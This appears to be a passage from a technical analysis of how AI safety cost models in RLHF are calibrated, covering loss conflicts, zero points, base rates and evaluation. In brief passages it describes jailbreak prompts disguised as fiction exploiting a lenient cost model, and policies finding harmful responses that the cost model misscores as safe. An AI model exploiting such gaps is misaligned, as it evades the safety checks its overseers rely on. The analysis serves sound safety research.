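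The penalty on squared costs causes a slight departure from the rule that the average prediction equals the average label, because the penalty changes when the same amount is added to every cost. With a penalty of strength μ, the average prediction exceeds the average label by −μ times the average cost. At Dai and colleagues' setting of 0.01, an average cost of −2 would put the average prediction two percentage points above the average label.

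A correct average is a weak form of calibration, though. A cost model's mean predicted probability will closely match the base rate on its training data whether or not the two terms conflict. In the 95% row, both predictions are off by eleven points, in opposite directions, but the mean is exactly right.

### Do comparisons overwhelm labels?

Pandit and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) make a much stronger claim about the conflict. They argue that comparisons outnumber labels so heavily that a combined loss can push a response's score above zero even if the response is labeled safe, and that about five responses are enough for this to happen. They call this a structural property of pairwise ranking, not a calibration issue, and say it gets worse as the dataset grows. They propose dropping the comparisons and training on labels alone.

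The argument rests on a toy example in their Appendix C. Response y₁ is "very safe" and has a cost fixed at −0.9. Response y₂ is also labelled safe, but raters always judge it more harmful than y₁. An unsafe response, y₃, appears in the setup and plays no part in the calculation. With K responses there are N = K(K−1)/2 comparisons, and the appendix writes the part of the loss that involves the cost C₂ of y₂ as

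−N · log σ(C₂ + 0.9) − K · log σ(−C₂)

Setting the derivative to zero gives N/K = σ(C₂)(1 + e^(C₂ + 0.9)). At C₂ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 2. Since N/K = (K−1)/2, K is about 5. The algebra is correct, and solving the equation with K = 5 gives a cost C₂ of +0.12.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that y₂'s label is counted K times. Equation 6 instead repeats the label in every pair, so N comparisons of y₂ with y₁ include N copies of it. N then cancels, and C₂ is half of −0.9, or −0.45, for any number of comparisons.

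| Responses, K | Comparisons per label in Appendix C | Cost of y₂ in Appendix C | Cost of y₂ under equation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.12 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 2.5 | +0.31 | −0.45 |

The same holds for K different responses that are all labelled safe. Suppose the response with the highest predicted cost has reached zero and the others are below it. Each of its K−1 comparisons pushes its cost up with a strength below 1/2, and each of the K−1 copies of its label pushes it down with a strength of exactly 1/2, so its cost must fall. More data of the same kind strengthens both pushes equally, so the problem doesn't grow with the dataset either.

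The other assumption is that the cost of y₁ is fixed at −0.9, which Pandit and colleagues justify by supposing that the estimate for y₁ is already perfect. But a cost of −0.9 means a 29% chance of being unsafe, which is a strange value for a very safe response that raters always label safe. If the cost weren't fixed, both the label and the comparisons would lower it, and nothing would raise it. Even with the appendix's count of labels, C₂ turns negative once y₁ falls below −ln(K − 2), which is −1.10 for five responses and −1.39 for six. When both scores are free, y₁ falls below that point and both responses end up on the safe side.

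Appendix D of the same paper gives a second example, in which the scores are already good, with −0.916 for a safe response and +2.609 for an unsafe one. Pandit and colleagues report a Bradley-Terry loss of 11.736 and a combined loss of 12.212, and conclude that training would penalise a model that is already right. However, they put the safe response in the place of y_w, which in Safe RLHF stands for the more harmful one, so the formula penalises the correct order. With the responses in their proper places, the Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.03 and the combined loss only 0.44. Even with the responses swapped, the formula gives 3.55 and 3.96, not the printed figures.

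The claim fails for equation 6 as Dai and colleagues wrote it, but it does apply to nearby losses. The earlier BeaverTails version gives labels half as much weight, which is the same balance as Appendix C with five responses. With that balance, holding the safer response's score anywhere between −1.10 and zero would leave the other response's score above zero, despite its safe label.

In practice, several things can stop a score from changing. The most obvious is disagreement among raters. For example, the first ultrasonic device's cost score stops falling because 30% of raters call the device unsafe. Under equation 6, this isn't enough to flip the sign of the other device's score unless raters are also divided about that device, as they were in the worked example.

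Shared features can have the same effect without any disagreement. A network gives similar costs to responses it can't distinguish, so p₂ is effectively the share of unsafe labels in the whole group. A refusal that names a danger may share most of its vocabulary with an answer that explains how to cause it. If 45% of such a group is unsafe, labels alone would give the refusal a cost of −0.20, and sharp comparisons with even safer refusals could raise it above zero. This might contribute to the keyword sensitivity that Pandit and colleagues observed in Dai and colleagues' cost model, although a classifier trained only on labels can also become sensitive to keywords.

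Regularisation is the weakest candidate. The squared-cost penalty pulls scores towards zero but exerts no pull at zero, so under equation 6 it can't move an always-safe response's score across zero by itself. With the BeaverTails weights it could, because it would stop the safer response's score from falling far enough. For a single pair, this would take a penalty of about 0.34, which is 34 times the largest value Dai and colleagues used.

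### The same question in search ranking

Researchers in search ranking have studied a similar question. They derive both losses from the same clicks and ask whether the same solution minimizes both.

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues show in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2023) that different scores minimize the logistic loss and softmax, a ranking loss that scores a whole list at once. Softmax gives item i a predicted share of exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over the list. The loss is lowest when this share equals P_i divided by the sum of the P_j, where P_i is the probability of a click on item i. The best score is therefore ln P_i plus a constant shared by the whole list. The logistic loss is lowest when the score is ln P_i − ln(1 − P_i). If two items have click probabilities of 20% and 80%, softmax places their scores 1.39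 apart and the logistic loss places them 2.77 apart. For probabilities of 1% and 2%, the gaps are 0.69 and 0.70, so the conflict nearly disappears when clicks are rare.

The derivation replaces each click with its probability before dividing by the number of clicks in the list. Without that shortcut, and with independent clicks, the softmax distance in the first example is 1.79, closer to 2.77 but still well short of it. The remaining mismatch comes from lists with several clicks. If a list has exactly one click, the chance that it fell on item i is proportional to the odds P_i/(1 − P_i), and the two losses agree again. The conflict in the harm data has a similar source, namely pairs in which both responses have the same label.

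*Regression compatible ranking* keeps the logistic loss and changes the ranking loss. It replaces exp(s_i) with σ(s_i), so the predicted share becomes σ(s_i) divided by the sum of the σ(s_j). If every σ(s_i) equals P_i, the logistic loss is at its minimum and the shares are also correct. Halving every σ(s_i) leaves the shares unchanged, so the new ranking loss doesn't determine the scores alone, and the logistic loss sets the scale.

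Bai and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of search queries, with documents labelled relevant or not. Each cell of the table shows ranking quality (higher is better), then calibration error (lower is better).

| Training loss | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic only | 0.4626 / 0.1216 | 0.6852 / 0.1807 | 0.6560 / 0.0275 |
| Logistic and softmax | 0.4665 / 0.1509 | 0.7008 / 0.1852 | 0.6861 / 0.0271 |
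| Logistic and compatible ranking | 0.4680 / 0.1275 | 0.7050 / 0.1550 | 0.6900 / 0.0242 |

The compatible loss beats the ordinary combination in all three collections, with small gains in ranking and larger ones in calibration. It is better calibrated than the logistic loss alone on two collections and slightly worse on Web30K. This comparison slightly favors the logistic loss, because Bai and colleagues chose the logistic models for accurate probabilities and the combined models for ranking.

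They also tried both combinations on YouTube Search, comparing them with a model trained with the logistic loss. Softmax improved ranking quality by 0.15% but worsened one measure of click-prediction accuracy by 0.37%. The compatible loss improved ranking quality by 0.13% and the same accuracy measure by 0.22%, though its logistic loss rose by 0.03%. In a live test with millions of users, the new model raised the rate of clicks from search by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

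A later paper, *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), claims that the two terms also conflict when the ranking loss is pairwise, as in equation 6. Its theorem states that the pairwise loss and the logistic loss have different optimal solutions, which contradicts Menon and Williamson's lemma. The proof mistakenly sets σ(s₁ − s₂) equal to P₁(1 − P₂), the probability that a user clicks item 1 and not item 2. The pairwise loss includes only pairs with exactly one click, so σ(s₁ − s₂) should equal the probability that the user clicked item 1, given exactly one click. No scores can satisfy the proof's equation for both orders of the pair, because σ(s₁ − s₂) and σ(s₂ − s₁) add up to 1, whereas P₁(1 − P₂) and P₂(1 − P₁) add up to less than 1 unless exactly one click is certain. With the correct probability, the two losses share a minimum whenever clicks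 are independent.

Their experiments still show a trade-off. They trained models on 1.88 billion records from the video search of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, and measured ranking by how often a model placed clicked items above unclicked ones.

| Training loss | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic only | 0.6076 | 0.0047 |
| Pairwise only | 0.6110 | 0.5438 |
| Both | 0.6089 | 0.0057 |

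Adding the pairwise loss made calibration slightly worse and brought only part of that loss's gain in ranking. This can happen even when the two losses share a minimum, because a shared minimum guarantees agreement only for a model that can reach the true probabilities. Any other model has to make some errors, and the two losses penalise different errors. Clicks on a results page are also unlikely to be independent, since a user who has found a good video may stop looking.

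Zhang and colleagues also found that each loss can improve what the other targets. When they varied the weights in their own system, too little ranking loss hurt calibration and too little logistic loss hurt ranking. They point out that a search without clicks produces no pairs, so the system can learn from it only through the logistic loss. To avoid the remaining trade-off, their system produces ranking scores first, and a separate module then converts them to probabilities. They block the module's training signal from reaching the ranking scores.

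The compatible loss would help a cost model less than it helps in search. In search, clicks determine the comparisons, so the right choice of loss can make the minima coincide. Harm comparisons also depend on judgments that the labels don't determine. For the two ultrasonic devices, the compatible loss would require q = 0.45/(0.30 + 0.45), or 60%, instead of 66%. If 95% of raters find the all-night device worse, the conflict remains. No formula that computes all three probabilities from the same two costs can remove it for every pair. The model needs another adjustable quantity, such as a noise scale that varies between pairs or a second output.

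## What decides where zero falls

The safety labels determine where zero falls, but only relative to the training data, which contains one policy's responses and one group of raters' judgments. At best, a cost of zero means that a response like those has even odds of being labeled "unsafe". With different responses, raters or labeling rules, the same cost can mean something else.

### The share of unsafe responses

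Safe RLHF started from nearly balanced data. In the first round, 51.4% of labels were "unsafe", counting both labels in every pair. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of responses harmful for Alpaca-7B, the starting model, and 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the policy after three rounds of training.

Suppose a cost model is calibrated on responses like Alpaca-7B's, so that a cost of zero means a 50% chance of being unsafe. Of 10,000 such responses, 5,308 are unsafe and 4,692 are safe. If 200 have a cost of about zero, 100 of them are unsafe and 100 are safe, which is 1.88% of all the unsafe responses and 2.13% of all the safe ones. Of 10,000 responses from Beaver-v3, only 245 are unsafe and 9,755 are safe. If the same percentages hold, about 5 unsafe and 208 safe responses have a cost of about zero, so a response with that cost now has about a 2% chance of being unsafe.

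The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a response with a given cost is unsafe equal the odds for the whole dataset, multiplied by how much more common that cost is among unsafe responses than among safe ones. If only the base rate changes, from b to τ, only the first factor changes. In logarithms,

corrected cost = cost + ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − ln(b/(1 − b))

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the same correction for the constant in a logistic regression. With b = 53.08% and τ = 2.45%, the correction is −3.684 − 0.123, or −3.81.

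| Cost | Chance of being unsafe, base rate 53.08% | Chance of being unsafe, base rate 2.45% |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 14% |
| 3.81 | 98% | 50% |

The cost at which a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe moves to 3.81. A developer who still used zero as the cutoff would reject many responses that raters consider safe. Ranking accuracy within prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the correction is the same for every response and so doesn't change their order.

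### Why the correction fails for a trained policy

The correction assumes that unsafe responses have become less common, but that the kinds of unsafe and safe responses haven't changed. King and Zeng show how this can go wrong with the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ from the people in the sample in how readily they see a doctor, and changing the constant can't correct for that.

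A trained policy breaks the assumption because training penalises high costs, so the unsafe responses that remain are disproportionately ones that the cost model scored low. In the simplest case, a developer keeps Alpaca-7B as it is and discards most responses with high costs. The base rate of unsafe responses falls, but half of the remaining responses with a cost of zero are still unsafe. No correction is needed in this case, and subtracting 3.81 would wrongly lower a calibrated 50% estimate to 2%.

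The share of raters who would call a particular text unsafe doesn't depend on how often a policy generates it. A cost model that predicted this share correctly for every text would need no correction for any policy. The base rate matters because real networks give similar costs to responses they can't distinguish, and the proportion of those responses that are unsafe depends on the policy that generated them.

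Optimisation can also make responses with a given cost score more dangerous than before, if the policy finds harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show a mild form of this with a reward model whose positive scores mean "acceptable". They generated several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Going from one response to 32 raised the average quality, but the number of unacceptable responses with positive scores also rose, from 104 to 210. Choosing by score also favours responses whose scores are too high by mistake, and this applies to harm too, although the numbers don't carry over because the experiment used film reviews and simulated raters.

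The 2% figure therefore shows how far a change in base rate alone could move the zero point, not Beaver-v3's actual risk at a cost of zero. Estimating that risk requires new labels on the new policy's responses. Dai and colleagues collected new data from the latest policy in each round and trained a new cost model on it, so a cost of zero may not mean the same thing in round one and round three.

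### Balancing the classes

Developers can also change the base rate themselves. If 2.45% of responses are unsafe, 10,000 labels contain only 245 unsafe examples, so developers may want to collect more of these or discard safe ones until the classes are equal in size.

Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, study surveys that sample people according to what they chose. In their example, interviewing train passengers at the station and drivers at the car park is cheaper than visiting commuters at home, but the number of interviews at each place then determines the share of train passengers in the data. Fitting a standard logit model of people's choices to such data gives the wrong constants, though the other coefficients remain correct.

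King and Zeng's data on international conflict show how large the error can be. Of 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year, only 1,042 involve a war. A researcher could keep all the wars and an equal number of peaceful records, which would save nearly all the work of collecting further data. Without a correction, a model fitted to this smaller sample would give log-odds that are 5.67 too high, so it would predict a 50% chance of war when the true chance was 0.34%.

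*An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models* (Imbens, 1992) gives the formula behind this. In the altered sample, each outcome's probability is its true probability times the ratio of its share in the sample to its share in the population, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Balancing data that are 2.45% unsafe multiplies the "unsafe" probability by 20.4 and the "safe" probability by 0.51 before rescaling. A response with a true 2.45% chance of being unsafe then gets a cost of zero instead of −3.68.

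Developers can rebalance such data if they correct for it, so Rho and Lee's conclusion that they must not rebalance at all is stricter than necessary. King and Zeng describe two corrections. One subtracts the constant after training. The other, from Manski and Lerman, weights each class by its true share divided by its share in the sample, which here gives unsafe labels a weight of 0.049 and safe labels 1.95. Both require the true base rate, so the mistake is to rebalance the data without recording the original class shares.

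The first remedy is exact only for some models. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) shows that in models where some options share unobserved influences, choice-based sampling generally biases the other coefficients too. Equation 6 isn't a plain logistic regression either. If its ranking and classification terms conflict, rebalancing the labels also changes the compromise between them, and subtracting a constant doesn't fully undo this.

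Selecting whole pairs causes more trouble. Suppose a developer keeps only mixed pairs because they seem to show the boundary most clearly. Among mixed pairs of the two ultrasonic devices, the all-night version is the unsafe one 66% of the time. Equation 6 then gives the bark-triggered device a cost of −0.44 and the all-night device a cost of +0.44. Zero is exactly halfway between them, as it would be for any two responses, however safe or dangerous both were. Since every remaining pair has one safe and one unsafe response, the base rate is always 50%, and the labels contain no more information about absolute safety than the comparisons do.

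For evaluation, Dai and colleagues also trained a "unified" cost model on "evenly balanced" preference data from all three rounds. "Evenly balanced" could mean equal amounts of data from each round or equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses. These two mixtures would put zero in different places, and neither matches the responses of any single policy.

### The labelling rule

Raters following Dai and colleagues' guidelines call a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. Pandit and colleagues count "any content with possible malicious utility" as unsafe, regardless of the user's intent.

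Under the first rule, 30% of raters called the bark-triggered device unsafe, which gives it a cost of −0.85. Under the second, raters might reason that someone could use such a device to torment a dog. If 80% now call it unsafe, its cost should rise to +1.39. The cost changes sign even though raters can still rank the device as more harmful than talking to the neighbour and less harmful than opening the gate.

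Adding the same constant to every cost can't correct for a change of rule, because the change affects some responses more than others. Advice to talk to the neighbour has no obvious malicious use, so its cost should barely move, while the device's cost rises by more than 2. A developer who adopts a new rule therefore has to collect new labels, at least for the kinds of response on which the old and new rules disagree.

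The old comparisons may also stop fitting the new labels. With opening the gate at 90% and the device at 30%, the labels imply that 95% of raters find opening the gate worse. If the device moves to 80%, they imply only 69%. If raters still judge opening the gate worse 95% of the time, the ranking and classification terms would conflict, even though the raters haven't changed their minds about which response is worse.

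Small details of a rule can matter near the boundary. Suppose a rater has an independent 5% chance of seeing a risk in each category. With 14 categories, the rater calls the response unsafe with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. With 13 it would be 49%, so removing one category would change the sign of the cost. In practice, a rater's doubts about different categories are hardly independent, but a rule that requires safety in every category still becomes stricter with each one added.

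### One standard for every prompt

Dai and colleagues' virtual response y_0 has a cost of zero for every prompt, and their raters apply one set of guidelines throughout. Rho and Lee instead use a model from economic research on choice, in which a rater can reject all the responses on offer and the quality needed to avoid rejection depends on the prompt. A response's score is its quality minus that threshold.

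The two formulas differ less than they appear to, because a cost model takes both the prompt and the response as input. It can learn a stricter standard for some prompts if the labels reflect one. Whether it learns one standard or several therefore depends mainly on what the raters are told.

Rho and Lee argue for many zero points, noting that people expect precision from a factual answer but tolerate small errors in creative writing. The harm a vague answer can do also depends on the question. A vague answer could kill a dog if the question is how much chocolate it can eat, but not if the question is how often to brush it.

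The main argument for a single standard is that users write the prompt and can lie in it. Pandit and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as role-play or fiction. If raters are more lenient with fiction, the cost model will learn to give it lower costs, and a user can exploit this by claiming to write a novel. A single standard also makes costs easier to average across prompts. Suppose one of two equally harmful responses gets a cost of +0.5 under a strict standard, and the other gets −0.5 under a lenient one. Their average is zero, which is a poor measure of how harmful either is.

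The second argument seems stronger for dangerous information, because the harm doesn't depend on the story around it. The first seems stronger for careless advice, because the prompt determines how much harm a mistake would do.

Even under a single standard, a response's cost depends partly on how often responses to that type of prompt are unsafe. If 90% of the training responses to some type of prompt are unsafe, the cost based on the prompt alone should be 2.20. A response should get a negative cost only if its wording is more than nine times as common among the safe responses to such prompts as among the unsafe ones.

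This might explain part of an error that Pandit and colleagues found. A user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response is a refusal that describes social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Experts consider it safe, but Dai and colleagues' cost model scores it at 0.70. Pandit and colleagues blame the alarming words in the refusal. Another possible cause is that earlier policies mostly gave harmful answers to such prompts. Scoring the same refusal after a harmless prompt would help separate the two explanations.

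### The other response in the pair

The last influence is which responses the raters compare. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. This is because the best fit only matches each response's average win rate against the sampled responses, so changing the sample can change both the averages and the scores.

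Suppose that 70% of raters find the second of three responses worse than the first, 70% find the third worse than the second, and 70% find the third worse than the first. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two percentages imply that 84% of raters would find the third response worse than the first, so no scores fit all three percentages. The table shows the best fit when all three responses are equally common, and when the third makes up 10% of the sample and the others 45% each.

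| Comparison | Raters | Fit, equally common | Fit, third response rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second worse than first | 70% | 64% | 68% |
| Third worse than second | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| Third worse than first | 70% | 76% | 78% |

The distance between the first two scores grows from 0.58 to 0.77, although no rater has changed their mind about anything.

Munos and colleagues' theorem covers only comparisons, but adding safety labels doesn't remove the problem. When 95% of raters found the all-night device worse than the bark-triggered one, equation 6 gave it a cost of +0.23. If the all-night device were instead paired with opening the gate, which 90% of raters call unsafe, and 95% found opening the gate worse, the device's cost would be −0.26. The sign depends on the other option in the pair, even though the same share of raters call the device unsafe in both cases. Checking the average prediction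 wouldn't reveal this, because the average is correct in both pairs.

The responses that Dai and colleagues compared changed as training went on, because each round's responses came from the newest policy. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model departs from its most likely wording, from 0.001 to 1.2. As the policy becomes safer, a borderline response is more often compared with safe ones. If those comparisons are more one-sided than the safety labels imply, they raise its cost. The falling share of unsafe responses lowers its cost, because fewer of the responses that the network represents similarly are unsafe. Scoring one fixed set of responses with the cost models from all three rounds would show which effect is larger.

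## Tests of the sign and of the probabilities

The zero point depends on the responses, raters and rules behind the labels, so one has to check it against labelled responses. Testing the sign means checking whether the responses with costs above zero are the ones raters call unsafe. It is more demanding to test the probabilities, which requires checking their calibration.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

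In 2023 Dai and colleagues measured the accuracy of the cost model from each of their three rounds. They also tested the unified cost model, trained on data from all three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Classification accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Ranking accuracy barely changed between rounds, but it had little room to rise. Raters agreed with each other 66.53% of the time on "safety", which probably refers to harmlessness comparisons. Two raters would agree that often if raters split 79 to 21 on every pair, since 0.79² + 0.21² is about 0.67. A model that always chose the majority's answer would match a single rater's choice 79% of the time. If some pairs divide raters more than others, the maximum possible accuracy is lower.

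The cost model also learned more about the order of responses than it could have from the safety labels alone. Only about 15% of the first-round pairs combined a safe response with an unsafe one. If the test set had the same proportion of these pairs and the model ordered all of them correctly, it must have ordered about 70% of the other pairs correctly to reach 74.47%.

The share of wrong signs rose after the first round, from 4.4% to 15.5%. The data had changed too, so the later model wasn't necessarily worse. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest policy with prompts written to make it fail, and added the successful ones to the data. In one example, the first-round policy refuses to name the ideal murder weapon but describes several candidates. Such a response is harder to classify than a plain refusal. Scoring the first-round test data with the third-round model, and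 the third-round test data with the first-round model, would show whether the test had become harder or the model weaker.

The first-round figure is surprisingly high. Raters in the BeaverTails project agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, and by the same reasoning no model could match single labels from such raters more than about 90% of the time. The figure may be higher because Dai and colleagues' raters were more consistent, or because the training and test data overlapped. Each response appears in two to five pairs, so if the researchers divided the data by pairs, the network was trained on many of the test responses and their labels.

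Accuracy also depends on the base rate of unsafe responses. Crowdworkers judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's evaluation responses harmful, so a model that called all of these responses safe would be 97.55% accurate. Separate rates for missed unsafe responses and false alarms would avoid this problem, but Dai and colleagues reported only overall accuracy.

None of these numbers measures calibration. Calibration is usually shown with a reliability curve, which plots the observed share of unsafe responses against the predicted probability. Dai and colleagues published no such curve in the paper or its appendices. They did plot the costs of individual responses, and the unified model's costs for Alpaca-7B's responses fell almost evenly on either side of zero. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, so zero was in roughly the right place on average, but the individual probabilities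 could still be wrong.

### Recall in Llama 2

Meta's 2023 experiment with Llama 2 isolates the classification term better because it compared a safety reward model trained on comparisons alone with one also trained with the auxiliary safety loss.

| | Ranking loss only | With safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average ranking accuracy | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Recall of unsafe responses | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the model classifies as unsafe, here using a probability threshold of 0.5. Adding the safety loss moved many unsafe responses across that threshold but hardly changed how the model ranked responses to the same prompt. In Meta's safety data, 18% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe response. Even if the whole gain in ranking accuracy came from these pairs, the model's accuracy on them rose by less than five percentage points.

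Average ranking accuracy depends on how many close pairs the test contains, so Meta's lower accuracy than Safe RLHF's doesn't mean that its model was worse. Meta's final safety model ordered 94.3% of pairs correctly when raters found one response significantly better, but only 55.3% when they found it negligibly better or were unsure.

The ranking-only model's 73.0% recall is an odd baseline. That model had no labels to fix the position of zero among its scores, so the position was arbitrary, and adding a constant to the scores could have produced any recall from 0 to 100%.

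Recall also doesn't measure how many safe responses a model wrongly flags. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe responses follow two bell curves of equal width, and the ranking-only model flagged 20% of the safe responses. Shifting all its scores until it caught 90.4% of the unsafe responses would make it wrongly flag 44% of the safe ones. Readers can't tell such a shift from a real improvement using the two recall figures alone.

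A real improvement is possible even though ranking accuracy barely changed. The safety loss also constrains the constants of different prompts relative to each other, an effect that ranking accuracy within prompts doesn't measure. This constraint could raise recall without adding false alarms, because a harmful answer to one prompt would more reliably score as less safe than a harmless answer to another.

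Meta also had people rate answers on a 7-point scale, and found that average reward rose with the rating despite the ranking-based training. This suggests the scores carry some information about single answers. It doesn't locate zero, and averages can hide differences between prompts. If each prompt adds its own random constant to the scores, averaging over many answers with the same rating largely cancels the constants.

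### A cost model that flagged nearly everything

Pandit and colleagues reported the worst published results for Dai and colleagues' cost model. They compared it with their own model, which they trained on safety labels alone. The table shows how many responses each model classified as safe. "CS-RLHF" is the policy that Pandit and colleagues trained.

| Responses tested | Dai and colleagues' model | Pandit and colleagues' model | Safe according to people |
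|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the Safe RLHF policy | 94 | 786 | at least 714 |
| 1,000 from the CS-RLHF policy | 230 | 898 | at least 842 |
| 450 from the Safe RLHF policy, XSTest prompts | 32 | 412 | 400 |
| 450 from the CS-RLHF policy, XSTest prompts | 137 | 434 | 416 |
| 1,000 from the Safe RLHF test data | 44 | 452 | 466 |

Of the 94 responses that Dai and colleagues' model classified as safe in the top row, human experts judged 86 safe. The model therefore classified at most 12% of the safe responses correctly.

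XSTest is a public benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing time at the airport, and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues' score is 0.7 times the share of "correct non-refusals" on the harmless prompts plus 0.3 times the share of "correct refusals" on the harmful ones. Dai and colleagues' cost model had 18 correct non-refusals and 14 correct refusals on the Safe RLHF policy's responses, for a score of 0.07, and it scored 0.32 on the CS-RLHF policy's responses. Pandit and colleagues' model scored 0.91 on the Safe RLHF policy's responses and 0.96 on the CS-RLHF policy's.

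A cost model that flags nearly everything should do badly on harmless prompts and well on harmful ones, yet Dai and colleagues' model got only 14 of 200 on the harmful prompts. The counts make sense if a "correct refusal" is a refusal that the cost model passes as safe, which is the definition used in the table above. A cost model that passed all 450 responses would then score a perfect 1. This would also explain how Pandit and colleagues' model beat the human verdict, which scored 0.89 and 0.92. The XSTest results confirm that Dai and colleagues' model passes very few responses, but a high score on this measure doesn't show that a cost model can tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

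The test data favoured Pandit and colleagues' model in the top two rows, because the model had been trained on the same kind of material. They assembled 3,680 prompt-response pairs, trained on 2,500 of them and kept the rest for testing. A human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the 3,680 pairs, including safe answers that contain alarming words.

Different labelling rules are a less likely explanation. Pandit and colleagues' rule is stricter, which should make the older model look too lenient. However, their annotators accepted educational answers that mention dangerous things, and Dai and colleagues' raters may have rejected some of these.

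The test in the bottom row of the table largely avoids both problems. Pandit and colleagues retrained their model on the Safe RLHF training data and tested both models on 1,000 responses with Safe RLHF's own labels. Dai and colleagues' model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, so its accuracy was 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had measured 84.5% to 95.6%.

A misplaced cutoff could account for the whole discrepancy. Suppose the costs of safe and unsafe responses follow bell curves of equal width, and the best cutoff classifies 85.83% of responses correctly, as the unified model did. A cutoff low enough to flag 422 of the 466 safe responses should then miss fewer than one of the 534 unsafe responses, and Pandit and colleagues counted no misses. Raising the cutoff back to its best value would restore an accuracy of about 86%.

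It is unclear how the cutoff might have moved. Pandit and colleagues report both models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and use 0.5 as the cutoff for their own model. Dai and colleagues' costs can be any number, and Pandit and colleagues don't explain how they converted them. A conversion that put a cost of zero somewhere other than 0.5 would shift the cutoff for every response. The cost model may also have come from a different round than the test responses.

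A better cutoff wouldn't correct every error. Dai and colleagues' model gave 0.985 to a refusal to suggest a place for a murder and 0.839 to an answer, labelled unsafe by people, about smuggling information past surveillance, so no cutoff can pass the refusal and flag the answer. A cutoff of 0.835 would correctly but narrowly pass refusals to help someone buy cannabis (0.833) or beat up a spouse (0.830). Pandit and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are.

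The top row gives another reason to doubt that the costs order responses well. The 94 responses that the model passed have the lowest costs, yet 8 of them (9%) were unsafe. Of all 1,000 responses, between 7% and 29% were unsafe, depending on how many of those flagged by Pandit and colleagues' model were actually unsafe. A score that ordered these responses well would have put almost no unsafe ones in its safest tenth. But on the Safe RLHF test data, all 44 responses that the model passed were safe. The costs seem to order responses well on familiar data but less well on prompts written to deceive.

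Pandit and colleagues' own model classified 97.0% of the Safe RLHF test responses correctly. They attribute this accuracy to the switch from comparisons to labels, but they also started from a different network, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained for safe conversation. Training the same network with and without the ranking term would show how much the comparisons matter.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

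Two standard methods convert scores into calibrated probabilities after training. They also help show whether a model has the wrong zero point or ranks responses in the wrong order.

Platt scaling, which John Platt described in 1999, converts a cost c into the probability σ(a·c + b). A developer chooses the a and b that make the labels most probable on a set of labelled responses that the model hasn't trained on. Changing b moves the zero point, and changing a stretches or compresses the scale. The new boundary between safe and unsafe lies at c = −b/a. King and Zeng's correction for a changed base rate is a special case, with a fixed at 1 and b calculated from the two base rates.

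Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance that a response is unsafe never falls as its cost rises. It sorts the labelled responses by cost and gives each a starting value of 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two and assigns both their average. It repeats this until no value is lower than the one before. The result is a step function that converts each cost into a probability.

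If a is positive, neither method reverses the order of two responses, so neither can correct a wrong order. The table below uses invented data to show the share of responses that raters label unsafe in each of four equal-sized groups, under four faults.

| Cost | Model's probability | Misplaced zero | Overconfidence | Wrong shape | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 1% | 18% | 10% | 5% |
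| −1 | 27% | 5% | 38% | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 62% | 88% | 30% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Repair | | Platt, b = −2 | Platt, a = 0.5 | isotonic | none |

If the zero is misplaced, subtracting 2 from every cost makes all four probabilities correct. If the probabilities are overconfident, halving every cost does the same. If the shape is wrong, Platt scaling can't correct it, because its best curve still gives the two middle groups about 27% and 73%. Isotonic regression fits all four shares. If the order is wrong, isotonic regression merges the two middle groups and gives both 45%, which is correct for them together but no longer distinguishes them.

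Pandit and colleagues' test could be extended by fitting a and b to half of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses and classifying the other half. If accuracy rose to about 86%, that would mean the model's order was mostly right and its cutoff was wrong. If accuracy stayed low even with isotonic regression, that would mean the order was wrong. Meta's experiment would also have been more informative if the ranking-only model had received a fitted offset before the comparison.

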